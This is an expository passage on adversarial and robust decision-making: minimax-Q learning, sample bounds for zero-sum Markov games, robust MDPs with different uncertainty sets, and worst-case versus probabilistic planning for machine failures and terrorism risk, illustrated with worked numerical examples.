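The four policies were indistinguishable by win rate against random play. The Q-learner trained on random play looked best because it finished 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, while its minimax-Q counterpart finished 6,500. Neither Q-learner won any games against a challenger, although the other one had done best against the hand-written policy. Littman attributes that success to luck, since the Q-learner's defence happened to be perfect against that opponent.

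The game is symmetric, so a true minimax policy would win half its games against any challenger. Both minimax-Q policies won less than half, and Littman concludes that a million steps of training were not enough. He calls the policy trained against itself beatable "but only barely so", which seems too favorable a description of a 37.5% win rate. The challengers were also learners with limited training, so a perfect challenger might have reduced the win rates further.

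Changing the training opponent made little difference. Minimax-Q went from 35.0% to 37.5%, and Q-learning stayed at zero. The update rule mattered because minimax-Q has the same target policy whatever opponent it trains against, and a stronger opponent helps only by steering play to the important positions. But the Q-learners could produce only deterministic policies, which were bound to lose to a good enough challenger. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a learner that could randomise would have done if it had maximised its average payoff against random play.

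### How many samples a near-minimax policy needs

Theorists usually judge a pair of policies by how much the players could gain by deviating. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a pair an α-approximate equilibrium if the gap between the most the controller could earn against the opponent's policy and the least he could hold her to against hers is at most α. If both players in the machine game toss fair coins, she could earn 5.00 by always guarding A, and he could hold her to 0.91 by always breaking A, so the gap is 4.09.

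Take a game that lasts H periods, with S states, A actions for the controller and B for the opponent. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) quotes a lower bound on the number of complete plays that any method needs to bring the gap down to ε by self-play. It is of the order of

H³S(A + B)/ε².

Halving the permitted gap therefore takes four times as much data, and doubling the horizon takes eight times as much. For a one-player MDP, the corresponding figure is H³SA/ε². *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) points out that an MDP is a game in which one player has only one fixed action, so a game can't be easier than an MDP.

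If both players have ten actions, the lower bound is only twice that of the MDP, even though each state has a hundred pairs of actions. A learner that fills in a table like minimax-Q's has to estimate all of these pairs. In V-learning, each player instead keeps estimates only for its own actions and treats the other's behaviour as an arbitrary disturbance. Its bound grows with A + B, as the lower bound does, but has a higher power of the horizon, H⁵.

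*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) achieves the best growth in both respects, but it assumes a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any pair of actions. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents ME-Nash-QL, which learns from ordinary play and produces a single policy that uses only the current state and period, whereas earlier methods produced complicated mixtures of past policies. The method still depends on the product AB.

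The bounds in the next table count single periods of play, and a complete play has H periods. The last column compares each bound with the MDP's bound when each player has ten actions and the horizon is ten, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Periods needed, in order of magnitude | Relative to the MDP |
|---|---|---|
| One-player MDP, lower bound | H⁴SA/ε² | 1 |
| Zero-sum game, lower bound | H⁴S(A + B)/ε² | 2 |
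| With a simulator | H⁴S(A + B)/ε² | 2 |
| ME-Nash-QL | H⁴SAB/ε² | 10 |
| V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 200 |

These rates may hold only after a large number of samples. ME-Nash-QL's rate holds only once the number of samples exceeds SABH¹⁰, which is ten billion times SAB when the horizon H is ten.

*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the setting beyond zero-sum games to ones where both players may gain or lose together. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the answer is within ε of the truth with a probability chosen in advance. A single learner controls both players. For each state and pair of actions, it keeps the set of transition probabilities that fit the data, and it plans for the worst of them while steering play towards pairs it has rarely seen. With rewards of at most R, it needs on the order of R²H⁴S²AB/(p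 ε²) trajectories, where p is the smallest probability of reaching any relevant state and action pair. If the rarest of those pairs appears in only one trajectory in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times larger than if every pair always appeared.

Outside zero-sum games, an exact equilibrium in stationary policies may not exist. He and Parker's algorithm returns either an approximate equilibrium or a certificate that no exact one exists. The learner has to know in advance the rewards and which transitions are possible, so the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody anticipated.

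All of these methods except minimax-Q and R-Max let the designer choose how both sides play during training. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) considers a controller who faces an arbitrary opponent from the first period. Its algorithm picks the game most favourable to the controller among those that fit the data, then plays a minimax policy for that game. Over T periods, the total shortfall from the true game's value grows in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per period goes to zero.

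This result requires that play reach every state within a bounded expected time, whatever the players do. Wei and colleagues explain that an opponent could otherwise trap the learner in a bad state before it had learned to avoid it. The two-part machine doesn't meet this condition because it never restarts. A controller with only one machine may discover that A is the vital part by losing it, and no algorithm can prevent that without prior knowledge, so she needs a simulator or a supply of machines.

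### Why gradient steps circle the solution

Players can also learn by repeatedly adjusting their probabilities a little in whichever direction pays better against the other's current policy. Even in the one-period machine game this fails. Let the controller guard A with probability 1/2 + x and the opponent break A with probability 1/2 + y. Her expected payoff is 1/2 + 2xy, and with step size η the simultaneous updates are

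x ← x + 2ηy, y ← y − 2ηx.

If he favours A, she guards A more. He responds by moving to B, she follows him there, and he moves back to A. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution, x² + y², by 1 + 4η², so the players spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, they complete a turn about every 32 steps, and their distance from the solution nearly doubles with each turn.

Their averages do better. The updates imply that x averages (y₀ − y_T)/(2ηT) over T steps, where y₀ and y_T are the first and last values of y. This tends to zero as T grows, provided the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Many guarantees for learning in games are about averages, but Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, points out that such guarantees don't imply that the policies actually played will converge. An operator who stops training and installs the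 latest policy may get one from a bad point on the circle.

One remedy is to let the opponent learn much faster than the controller. By the time she takes a step, he has nearly found his most harmful reply, so she is in effect hill climbing on her worst-case payoff. In the one-period game, this payoff is the smaller of her two guarding probabilities, which end up oscillating around 1/2, never further from it than the size of her step. The opponent keeps switching between always breaking A and always breaking B, so the method gives a good policy only for the slower player.

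Regularisation stabilises both players' updates by penalising each player for moving away from an even mixture. With penalties of τx² and τy², each step first multiplies x and y by 1 − 2ητ and then adds the same terms as before. For η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the distance from the solution now shrinks by about 8% per step. The penalty does not shift the solution of this game, which is already an even mixture. In the full machine game, it would pull the controller away from guarding A with probability 0.76, so algorithms reduce the penalty as they run.

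Zhang combines regularisation with updates at two speeds, for players who see only the state, their own actions and their own payoffs. A fast average tracks how well the current policies are doing. The policies learn from values that change slowly, through small, capped corrections made only once the players have visited every state since the last change. The regularisation penalty becomes very large as any action's probability approaches zero, and it declines more slowly while the value estimates still have large errors.

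Zhang proves that the gap for the policies in use at round t shrinks like t^(−1/4), with high probability in all rounds at once. The best previous bound of this kind, by Cai and colleagues in 2023, was slightly worse than t^(−1/9). Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds under Zhang's bound, compared with more than 512 times as many under the older one. The constants are still large. One factor, (1 − γ)^(−9/4), is about 178 for γ = 0.9, and offsetting it alone takes a billion rounds. Zhang also assumes that every state remains reachable, which again excludes a machine that stops for good.

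The convergence result holds when both players use the algorithm. Zhang also proves that if the opponent's policy converges for some other reason, the learner approaches the best reply to it. Suppose the machine never stops, so every period is the same guessing game, and A faults 60% of the time by chance. Zhang's learner will approach always guarding A, which earns 0.6 per period but would earn nothing if a saboteur took over and broke B. Minimax-Q, given the same faults, will approach choosing which part to guard with a fair coin, which earns 0.5 per period in either case.

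## Treating a random failure as an opponent's move

Methods for computing minimax policies require an opponent with aims, so they do not apply directly to a worn bearing. To use them, a planner has to invent an opponent who causes the wear and decide what that opponent can do. The opponent may choose the moment of a failure or only its probability, may or may not see what the controller is doing, and may have to stop after a few attempts. On the two-part machine, the planner's decisions alone can put the controller's guarantee anywhere from 0 to almost 5.

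### An opponent who chooses the moment of failure

In *Cutting Your Losses*, Mguni (2019) gives the opponent, called the stopper, a single move. A robot collects rewards until the stopper ends the game, and then receives a final payoff G(s) that depends on its state s at that moment. In Mguni's main example, stopping the game means breaking an actuator, one of the motors that move the robot. The robot carries on with its remaining actuators, so G(s) is the most it can still earn from s. The stopper watches the state and picks the moment when the failure does the most damage.

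The value J of the game satisfies

J(s) = min{ G(s), max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] },

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The expression in square brackets is what the intact robot can expect if it takes action a and the stopper waits. He compares the best such figure with G(s) and takes whichever is lower. Mguni proves that the right-hand side is a contraction, like the Shapley operator, so repeated application leads to a single solution, and that this solution is the value of the game. The stopper's best rule is to break the actuator the first time the crippled robot would earn no more than the intact one. The robot's best reply is a policy that uses only the current state and the date.

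Mguni presents the method as a way to cope with both deliberate attacks and random stoppages. The paper begins with a payoff in which the failure time is drawn at random from a distribution f. But the problem it then solves replaces the random time with the worst one, and no longer depends on f.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 in each period it works at a high shelf and 0.6 in each period it works on the floor. An actuator may fail at the start of any period after the first. If the robot is at the shelf when this happens, it earns nothing more, but if it is on the floor, it can still earn 5. The discount factor is 0.9. The stopper causes the failure at the first opportunity, so the shelf is worth 1 and the floor is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.10. Against the stopper, the robot should therefore stay on the floor.

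If the actuator fails by chance, with probability 1% per period, staying on the floor is worth 5.92 and working at the shelf is worth 9.17. A robot that follows the worst-case policy therefore gives up more than a third of the value it could get, because of a failure that probably won't happen for a long time. The shelf remains the better choice until the failure probability reaches about 9% per period.

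The worst-case policy still offers some protection against random stoppages. A random failure time that is independent of the robot's plans is a mixture of fixed failure times, and none of these is worse for the robot than the stopper's choice. On the floor, the robot earns at least 5.10 on average at any failure rate. Mguni's claim to cover random stoppages is correct if "cover" means guaranteeing such a lower bound, but the policy is not the best response to a random failure.

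Mguni also wants the controller to avoid states in which failure is likely, for instance because they put a robot's joints under stress. But the equation for J contains no failure probability unless the planner has built one into the ordinary transitions. Without one, the policy avoids states where a failure would do a lot of harm, whether or not failures are likely there. If failures were a hundred times as common on the floor as at the shelf, the stopper would behave the same way and the robot would still stay on the floor.

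Mguni proposes a learning rule for a controller that doesn't know the transition probabilities. The rule approximates the value of carrying on intact by a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state. After each simulated step, it adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to the reward plus γ times the smaller of G and the estimate at the next state. Mguni proves that the weights converge. The resulting loss of payoff is at most 2/((1 − γ)√(1 − γ²)) times the error of the best possible weighting, a factor of about 46 when γ = 0.9.

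This rule needs the value of G in every state the robot visits, so for the actuator example someone has to solve the crippled robot's problem first. As printed, it also maximises only the immediate reward over actions. In the warehouse, this favours the shelf, and it's unclear how the robot would learn to prefer the floor. The main text reports no experiments that could clarify this.

### An opponent who chooses the failure law

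A milder opponent sets the probability of a failure and leaves the rest to chance. This is the idea behind robust Markov decision processes, in which the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie somewhere in an uncertainty set U. The controller looks for

max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P),

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted total under policy π and transition probabilities P. According to Grand-Clément, the subject goes back to Satia and Lave, who in 1973 already noticed its resemblance to stochastic games. Most of the theory came after 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to solve such problems by dynamic programming.

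For the two-part machine, the uncertainty set is a range of values for q, the probability that A is the part that faults. If the controller has records of 100 periods and A faulted in half of them, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6. The worst case in this range is q = 0.4, the controller's best policy is always to guard A, and her guarantee is 4. If the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true q, the true payoff has at least a 95% chance of meeting the guarantee. With records of 10,000 periods, the interval narrows to between 0.49 and 0.51, and the guarantee rises to 4.9.

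Collecting data like this makes sense only if the faults are random. A saboteur who has broken A half the time so far may break B every time from now on, so no amount of data would justify a range narrower than 0 to 1.

The range also doesn't have to include every value that q takes. Suppose that chance draws q afresh each period without telling the controller. Grand-Clément shows that only the average of q then matters. If q is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability in each period, the controller faces the same problem as if q were always 0.5. If she can bound the average between 0.4 and 0.6, she can guarantee 4, whereas a planner who let an opponent pick any q from 0.1 to 0.9 would guarantee only 2.40.

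### Why the law for each state has to be separate

With a general uncertainty set, finding the worst law can be very hard even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues, which uses a map of n towns with one-way roads between them. A traveller starts at home and moves at random from town to town. The controller has no decisions to make and earns 1 whenever the traveller is at home. The opponent sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into any town must add up to one, as must those on the roads out of it.

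The opponent wants to keep the traveller away from home. The rule about incoming roads implies that the average time between visits cannot exceed n steps, and the opponent does best if every round trip takes exactly n. This is possible only if some tour passes through every town once and returns home. Deciding whether the worst payoff is as low as 1/(1 − γ^n) therefore also decides whether the map has such a tour. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

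The rule about incoming roads makes the problem difficult because it links the opponent's choices in different towns. If he sends the traveller from one town to a second, he has less freedom in every other town with a road to the second. Without this rule, he could set the probabilities in each town separately and would only have to look for a route that never leads home.

An uncertainty set is called s-rectangular if the opponent can choose the law for each state without regard to his choices in other states. The name comes from the rectangle, in which the choice of x between a and b places no restriction on the choice of y between c and d. Once the controller's policy is fixed, such an opponent faces an ordinary MDP. His "action" in state s is to pick a law from U(s), the set of laws allowed there, and he can find the most harmful one by value iteration. The controller's own problem then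 has a Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over p of min over P in U(s) of Σ p(a) P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Here p is her probability distribution over actions in state s, and the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. Grand-Clément proves that if U is also closed and convex, the solution is her best guarantee, and that a stationary policy achieves it. She may have to randomise, as she does on the machine when q can be anything from 0 to 1.

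This equation generally can't be kept without the independence between states. Grand-Clément also proves that it gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting points only if the set is s-rectangular, or if adding all mixtures of its members makes it so.

Letting the opponent choose the probabilities in each state independently can make a plan look much worse than it is. Suppose a crew repairs the machine after every shift, so that no fault stops it for good. The controller guards A on day shifts and B on night shifts, and A faults with the same unknown probability q on both. She earns 1 with probability q by day and 1 − q by night. A change in q that lowers her expected earnings on one shift raises them on the other, so her total, counted from a day shift, is between 4.74 and 5.26 whatever q is. An s-rectangular set allows a different q by day and by night, because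 they are separate states. The opponent then sets q to 0 by day and 1 by night, and her plan is worth 0. If q has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the plan's worst-case value is 4.95 with a shared q and 4 with separate ones.

Sharing does not always help. Grand-Clément describes models in which a few common causes, such as the weather, drive the transitions in many states in known proportions. If the rewards do not depend on the next state, the opponent gains nothing by choosing a separate law for each state, because the worst law for each cause is the same in every state. If the rewards do depend on the next state, as they do when the controller earns a point for guarding the right part, finding the worst law is NP-hard even with a single common cause.

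An opponent who must make one choice and keep it may also reveal it. Suppose that one of the two parts in the machine with the repair crew is badly made and faults every time, but nobody knows which. The set now contains only q = 0 and q = 1. The best policy without memory is to toss a coin in every period, which is worth 5. A controller with memory tosses a coin once, sees which part faults, and guards that part from then on, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that the best policy for a general uncertainty set may need memory.

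The advantage disappears if the opponent can switch parts between periods, since what the controller learned in one period may be false in the next. It also disappears if the set includes q = 0.5, because nobody can predict a fair coin. In both cases she is back to 5. An opponent who can switch parts is therefore a poor model of a manufacturing defect, and a planner who uses one gives up most of what the controller could gain by learning.

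### What the opponent sees

An sa-rectangular set gives the opponent a separate choice for each combination of state and action. On the machine, he picks one q for when the controller guards A and another for when she guards B. This has the same effect as letting him see which part she is guarding. The Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

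As in a turn-based game, she has no reason to randomise. The equation is also easier to solve because each action has its own small minimisation problem.

Grand-Clément works out exactly how robust MDPs correspond to stochastic games. An sa-rectangular robust MDP is a turn-based game. In state s, the controller chooses an action a, which moves the game to an intermediate state (s, a). The opponent then chooses a probability distribution from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from it. Each period takes two steps, so each step discounts by √γ. An s-rectangular robust MDP with a convex set is a simultaneous game, in which the controller chooses an action while the opponent chooses the distributions for all actions in that state.

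Robust MDPs differ from stochastic games in two ways. The opponent in a robust MDP fixes his laws before play begins, while players in a stochastic game may randomise and react to everything that has happened. The controller in a robust MDP sees only the resulting states, while in a game she also sees the opponent's past choices. Neither difference matters for discounted payoffs, because both players then have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, and a convex set already contains the average of any laws the opponent might mix. For long-run averages, neither difference matters when the corresponding game is turn-based and the opponent has finitely many laws to choose from, but both can matter when the game is simultaneous. A good policy may then have to respond to the opponent's past moves, as in the Big Match, so theorems about simultaneous games do not automatically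 apply to robust MDPs.

The next table gives the controller's guarantee on the original machine, which stops for good if A faults while unguarded. The range for q widens down the rows, and the columns differ in whether the opponent sees which part she guards before he chooses q.

| Range for q | Opponent does not see the guard | Opponent sees the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
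| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2.40 | 2 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.40 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.40 | 0 |

For the three narrowest ranges, it makes no difference whether he sees her choice. Guarding A is best for any q above about 0.24, so she always does it and he learns nothing by watching. Once the range extends below 0.24, it includes laws under which guarding B is better, and she protects herself by making her choice unpredictable. Her guarantee then stays at 2.40 however wide the range becomes, provided he can't see her choice. If he can, unpredictability doesn't help her, and her guarantee gets worse with every further widening.

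A system may face a real opponent as well as uncertain failure probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies games in which two players move simultaneously and each transition probability lies in a known interval. It adds "nature", an imaginary player who picks the probabilities. In a zero-sum game, nature sides with the opponent, so the two act as one player and the result is an ordinary two-player game. If both players can gain or lose together, nature becomes a third player who tries to minimise their combined payoff.

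He and Parker built the method into PRISM-games, a program that checks guarantees such as a drone reaching its target with 95% probability whatever other aircraft do. On large test problems, zero-sum games with probability intervals took about as much effort to solve as games with exact probabilities. The method requires the lower bound on every possible transition's probability to be above zero, so q can range from 0.4 to 0.6 but not from 0 to 1.

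### An opponent with a limited number of moves

In the table, an opponent who can see the guard and choose any q holds the controller to 0 by making the worst choice in every period. A random failure law is unlikely to produce such a long run of bad luck. In 2012, Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a model called "lightning does not strike twice" that excludes it. The planner specifies a normal law and a deviation budget k. The opponent sees the state and the controller's action, and may replace the normal law with a worse one in at most k periods.

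If the normal law is that nothing fails, the budget caps the number of failures. A planner can choose the cap so that random failures will rarely exceed it. For example, if a part fails with probability 1% in each of 100 periods, the chance of exceeding a cap of three failures is only about 2%.

Under the budget, a departure today leaves one fewer for later, so the plain Bellman equation no longer works. Adding the number of remaining departures, j, to the state fixes this. Grand-Clément describes the result as a stack of k + 1 copies of the original problem. Each departure moves play to the next copy, and in the last one the opponent has no choices left. The enlarged problem is again a turn-based game, and the controller's optimal policy depends on both the original state s and j.

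Let the normal law for the machine be a fair coin, and let v(j) be its value when the opponent has j departures left. With none left, the controller guards A and v(0) = 5. With some left, guarding B is hopeless because he can break A at once. If she guards A, he can either wait, which gives her 0.5 + 0.9 v(j), or break B, which gives her 0.9 v(j − 1). Breaking B is always at least as harmful, so

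v(j) = 0.9 v(j − 1), and therefore v(k) = 5 × 0.9^k.

The opponent uses all his departures in the first k periods because discounting gives early losses the most weight. Each departure reduces what the decision-maker has left by a tenth.

The table compares this opponent with one who has the same budget but has to move without seeing which part she guards.

| Departures allowed | Opponent does not see the guard | Opponent sees the guard |
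|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.52 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 1.74 |
| No limit | 2.40 | 0 |

With a small budget, seeing the guard barely helps the opponent, because the controller expects to be back to a fair coin soon and so guards A nearly all the time anyway. An opponent who sees the guard needs seven departures to do slightly more damage (2.39) than one who has no limit but cannot see it. A planner unsure about the opponent's information can therefore avoid most of the resulting pessimism by limiting how often the opponent may act.

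The model assumes that the controller knows how many departures the opponent has used. Grand-Clément questions this, because a controller normally sees only what happened, not the probability law behind it. If B faults once, she cannot tell whether the fault came from a departure or from the normal coin. Against an opponent who sees the guard, she doesn't need to know, because guarding A is optimal however many departures he has left. Against an opponent who doesn't see the guard, she should guard A with probability 0.98 if he has one departure left and 0.80 if he has ten, so she cannot play optimally without knowing how many remain.

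Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalised the budget to k-rectangular sets, in which the laws the opponent has used so far may restrict his future choices in only k distinguishable ways. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and a budget of K departures has k = K + 1. The enlarged problem has at most k times as many states as the original. The method applies to problems with a fixed end in which play never returns to the same state, and it again assumes that the controller sees which laws the opponent has used. For some simple-looking sets, k is so large that the method is of little practical use.

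### Choosing an opponent for a fault that has none

A robust plan's pessimism depends on the size of the uncertainty set, what the opponent sees, and whether he can choose separately in each state. The assumptions made about these are not all equally justified when the failure is random.

By definition, a random fault doesn't respond to the controller's plans, so a planner can usually assume that the opponent moves without seeing the controller's action. On the machine with an unrestricted q, this raises the guarantee from 0 to 2.40. The exception is an action that physically changes the failure law. If guarding A puts more load on B, then B's fault rate depends on what the controller guards. In that case, if the planner knows neither rate, an sa-rectangular set describes the situation correctly without assuming that the opponent sees the action.

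The size of the set should reflect how much the planner knows about the failure law. If the fault is random, records can narrow the set. For the machine, a hundred periods of records are enough to raise the guarantee from 2.40 to 4. Risk measures, which average over the worst few percent of cases, are in effect another way to limit the set.

Independence between states is harder to give up, because the planner usually needs it to compute anything. The assumption is most misleading when a single unknown quantity affects many states in opposite directions, as in the example with two shifts. In such cases, the planner can at least check the finished policy against each plausible value of the shared quantity. In the example, a policy that looked worthless when the opponent could pick a different q for each shift earned at least 4.74 when he had to use the same q for both.

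## Modelling failures by their probabilities

Records of past faults can narrow a planner's uncertainty set, and if the faults really are random, she may not need to imagine an opponent. She can assign each failure a probability, include these probabilities in an ordinary Markov decision process and choose the policy with the highest expected reward. This uses information about likelihood that a worst-case plan ignores, but it can mislead her badly if someone is choosing the failures.

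### Hazard rates

A part's hazard rate is the probability that it fails in the next period, given that it has worked until now. If the rate is h_k in the k-th period of use, the part survives n periods with probability

(1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n).

If a part's failure rate is a constant h per period, the part lasts 1/h periods on average, and an old part that still works has the same expected remaining life as a new one.

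The hazard rate may also depend on what the controller does. Suppose the warehouse robot's actuator fails with probability 0.1% per period at the high shelf, where a failure ends the robot's earnings, and 10% on the floor, where the robot can keep working after a failure. The shelf is then worth 9.9 and the floor 5.5, so the robot should work at the shelf. A robot planning against Mguni's stopper would still stay on the floor.

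Wear makes the hazard rate rise with age, so the planner adds the part's age to the state. Suppose a part fails with probability 2% in its first period, 4% in its second, 6% in its third and so on. A failure costs 10, including the new part, while replacing a part that still works costs 2. Running every part until it fails costs 1.17 per period on average. Replacing parts after five periods costs 0.90, the lowest for any replacement age. Early replacement would waste money if the hazard rate were constant, or if a saboteur could break new parts as easily as old ones. A planner who models wear as an unrestricted opponent therefore has no reason to do preventive maintenance.

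### Visible and hidden faults

Many faults leave a system running but change how it behaves. The planner can add a health mode θ to the state, such as "both motors work" or "left motor dead", and specify the probabilities of moving between modes. If the controller can observe the mode, the Bellman equation still works with s replaced by (s, θ). The planner's best action in a healthy system then already allows for the chance of a fault, because the equation includes the value of the faulty modes.

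Control engineers use the name Markov jump systems for models in which the equations of motion switch with a random mode of this kind. For example, suppose a drone's distance from its course halves in every period in which its controller works and triples in every period of an outage. If outages occur independently with probability p, each period multiplies the average squared distance by

0.25(1 − p) + 9p,

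which is below 1 as long as p is less than about 0.086. An opponent who can cause an outage in every period makes the distance grow without limit, so a worst-case analysis would reject the drone however rare outages are.

Averages can also be misleading here. At p = 0.1, the average squared distance grows by 12.5% per period, but a typical drone's distance shrinks. After ten periods with one outage, it is 0.6% of what it was. The average grows because of rare runs of several outages in a row.

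Often the controller can't see the health mode and has to infer it. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The controller bases her actions on her belief, the probability she gives to each mode, which she updates by Bayes' rule after every observation.

If the two-part machine has a repair crew, no fault stops it for good. Part A causes 20% of the faults when it is healthy and 80% when it is worn, and B causes the rest. Between periods, a healthy A wears out with probability 5%, and the controller can't see whether it has. Each fault in A quadruples the odds that A is worn, and each fault in B divides them by four. If she starts with a 5% belief that A is worn, a fault in A raises it to 17%, and the chance that A has worn out since then raises it to 22%. A second fault in A raises it to 52%, and the chance of wear after that raises it to 55%. She then switches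 from guarding B to guarding A.

This rule is the best for random wear, but it's completely predictable. A saboteur who knows it can work out her belief, break the part she isn't guarding and keep her payoff at zero. Choosing which part to guard by coin toss would have earned her 0.5 per period.

Hidden modes also make planning harder. Twenty parts that may each be healthy or worn give more than a million modes, and a belief must assign a probability to each mode. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP over a fixed horizon is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as the Hamiltonian cycle problem. A game in which both players see everything can be much easier to solve than a model with hidden random failures.

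### How much data the controller needs

The original machine stops for good if A faults while unguarded, so the controller can collect data safely by guarding A. Suppose 10 of the first 20 faults are in A. The exact 95% confidence interval for q, the probability that a fault is in A, runs from 0.27 to 0.73. The probability of 10 or more faults in A is 2.5% when q is at the lower end of this interval, and the probability of 10 or fewer is 2.5% when q is at the upper end.

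Always guarding A is worth 10q, which is at least 2.7 over this interval. The minimax policy guarantees 2.40, so twenty observations are enough for guarding A to have the higher guarantee. With 5 faults in 10 observations, the interval starts at 0.19, so guarding A guarantees only 1.9. With 8 faults in 16 observations, it guarantees 2.47, slightly more than the minimax policy.

The data may also fail to show whether to guard A or B. If A causes 5 of the 20 faults, the interval for q runs from 0.09 to 0.49. At the best estimate, q = 0.25, guarding A is worth 2.5 and guarding B is worth 2.3. Over the whole interval, however, guarding A guarantees only 0.87 and guarding B only 0.94. The minimax policy still guarantees 2.40, and no other policy can guarantee more, because the interval includes the least favourable law, q = 0.24.

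The calculation assumes that q is constant and that the faults are independent. If the faults share a cause, such as a heatwave, twenty of them may provide little more information than one.

### Dividing a budget for protection

A planner who knows the failure probabilities should spend each unit of money where it prevents the most expected damage. A more likely failure therefore gets more protection, other things being equal, but usually not in proportion to its probability. Suppose two failures would each do damage D, and spending x on one lowers its damage to D/(1 + x). If both are worth some protection, the best plan makes 1 + x proportional to the square root of the failure's probability. With a large budget, a failure that is four times as likely gets about twice as much money.

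Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solve a simpler problem in which damage falls linearly with spending. They find that if a site is hit at random, the defender should concentrate her budget on the sites where it has the most effect, but if an opponent chooses the site, she should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both solutions differ from the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

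Suppose a failure would do damage of 100 at one site and 80 at another, and the defender has ten units of protection to allocate. Each unit cuts the damage by 5 at the first site or by 4 at the second. The table compares three allocations when exactly one site fails. The average assumes that each site is equally likely to fail.

| | Units at each site | Damage at first site | Damage at second site | Average | Worst |
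|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first site | 10 and 0 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Equal remaining damage | 6.7 and 3.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| In proportion to initial damage | 5.6 and 4.4 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 72.2 |

If a fair coin decides which site is hit, the defender should put everything on the first site. An opponent would then strike the second site and do damage of 80, so against him she should equalise the damage at 66.7. Compared with putting everything on the first site, equalising lowers the worst-case damage by 13.3 and raises the average damage by only 1.7. The proportional plan is worse than equalising on both measures.

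Concentrating the budget also makes the plan sensitive to the estimated probability. The whole budget should move to the second site as soon as the chance of a failure at the first drops below 4/9. A small error near that point does little harm because the two plans are about equally good there, but a large error can increase the expected damage considerably. If the true chance is 0.2, a defender who assumed 0.5 faces expected damage of 74 when she could have had 52.

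If the opponent strikes the first site with probability 4/9, the expected damage is 66.7 however the defender spends the money. The defender therefore gains nothing by keeping her plan secret or choosing it at random, unlike the controller of the two-part machine.

The advice to concentrate spending when failures are random depends on every unit spent having the same effect. When returns diminish, as in the square-root example, a planner who faces only random failures will often spread her money too.

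### When the attacker can read the assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. It began with studies of nuclear reactor accidents, and the US Department of Homeland Security later applied it to terrorism. The usual formula for terrorism risk multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would then do.

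Ezell and co-authors defended this approach in 2010, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In their view, every probability is conditional on what the assessor currently knows, so judging the chance of an attack is not fundamentally different from judging the chance of a flood.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that an attacker, unlike a flood, can respond to the risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. If he avoids the top two because he expects defences there, and the bottom two because they may be too difficult, he picks the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead copy the experts' first choice, which would make their top prediction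 come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

The attacker also chooses when to act, so the chance that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, depends on how long he is willing to wait. For example, suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attack on a random day succeeds half the time, but an attacker who waits for a day with a chance of at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time and waits about ten days on average.

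Keeping the assessment secret would not remove the problem, because the attacker may do his own research. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without defences, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. On her information, B is the better choice for the attacker, so a conventional assessment would lead her to defend only against B.

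But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B will work. It will with probability 0.6, and then he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which works 30% of the time. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and defending against both saves 576,000. The next table gives the expected deaths for this example in the three research situations that Brown and Cox consider. When he can research both plans and finds that both would work, he chooses A.

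| | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Defend against A only | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Defend against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation over all the attack probabilities that fit the defender's knowledge. Here she would defend against both plans.

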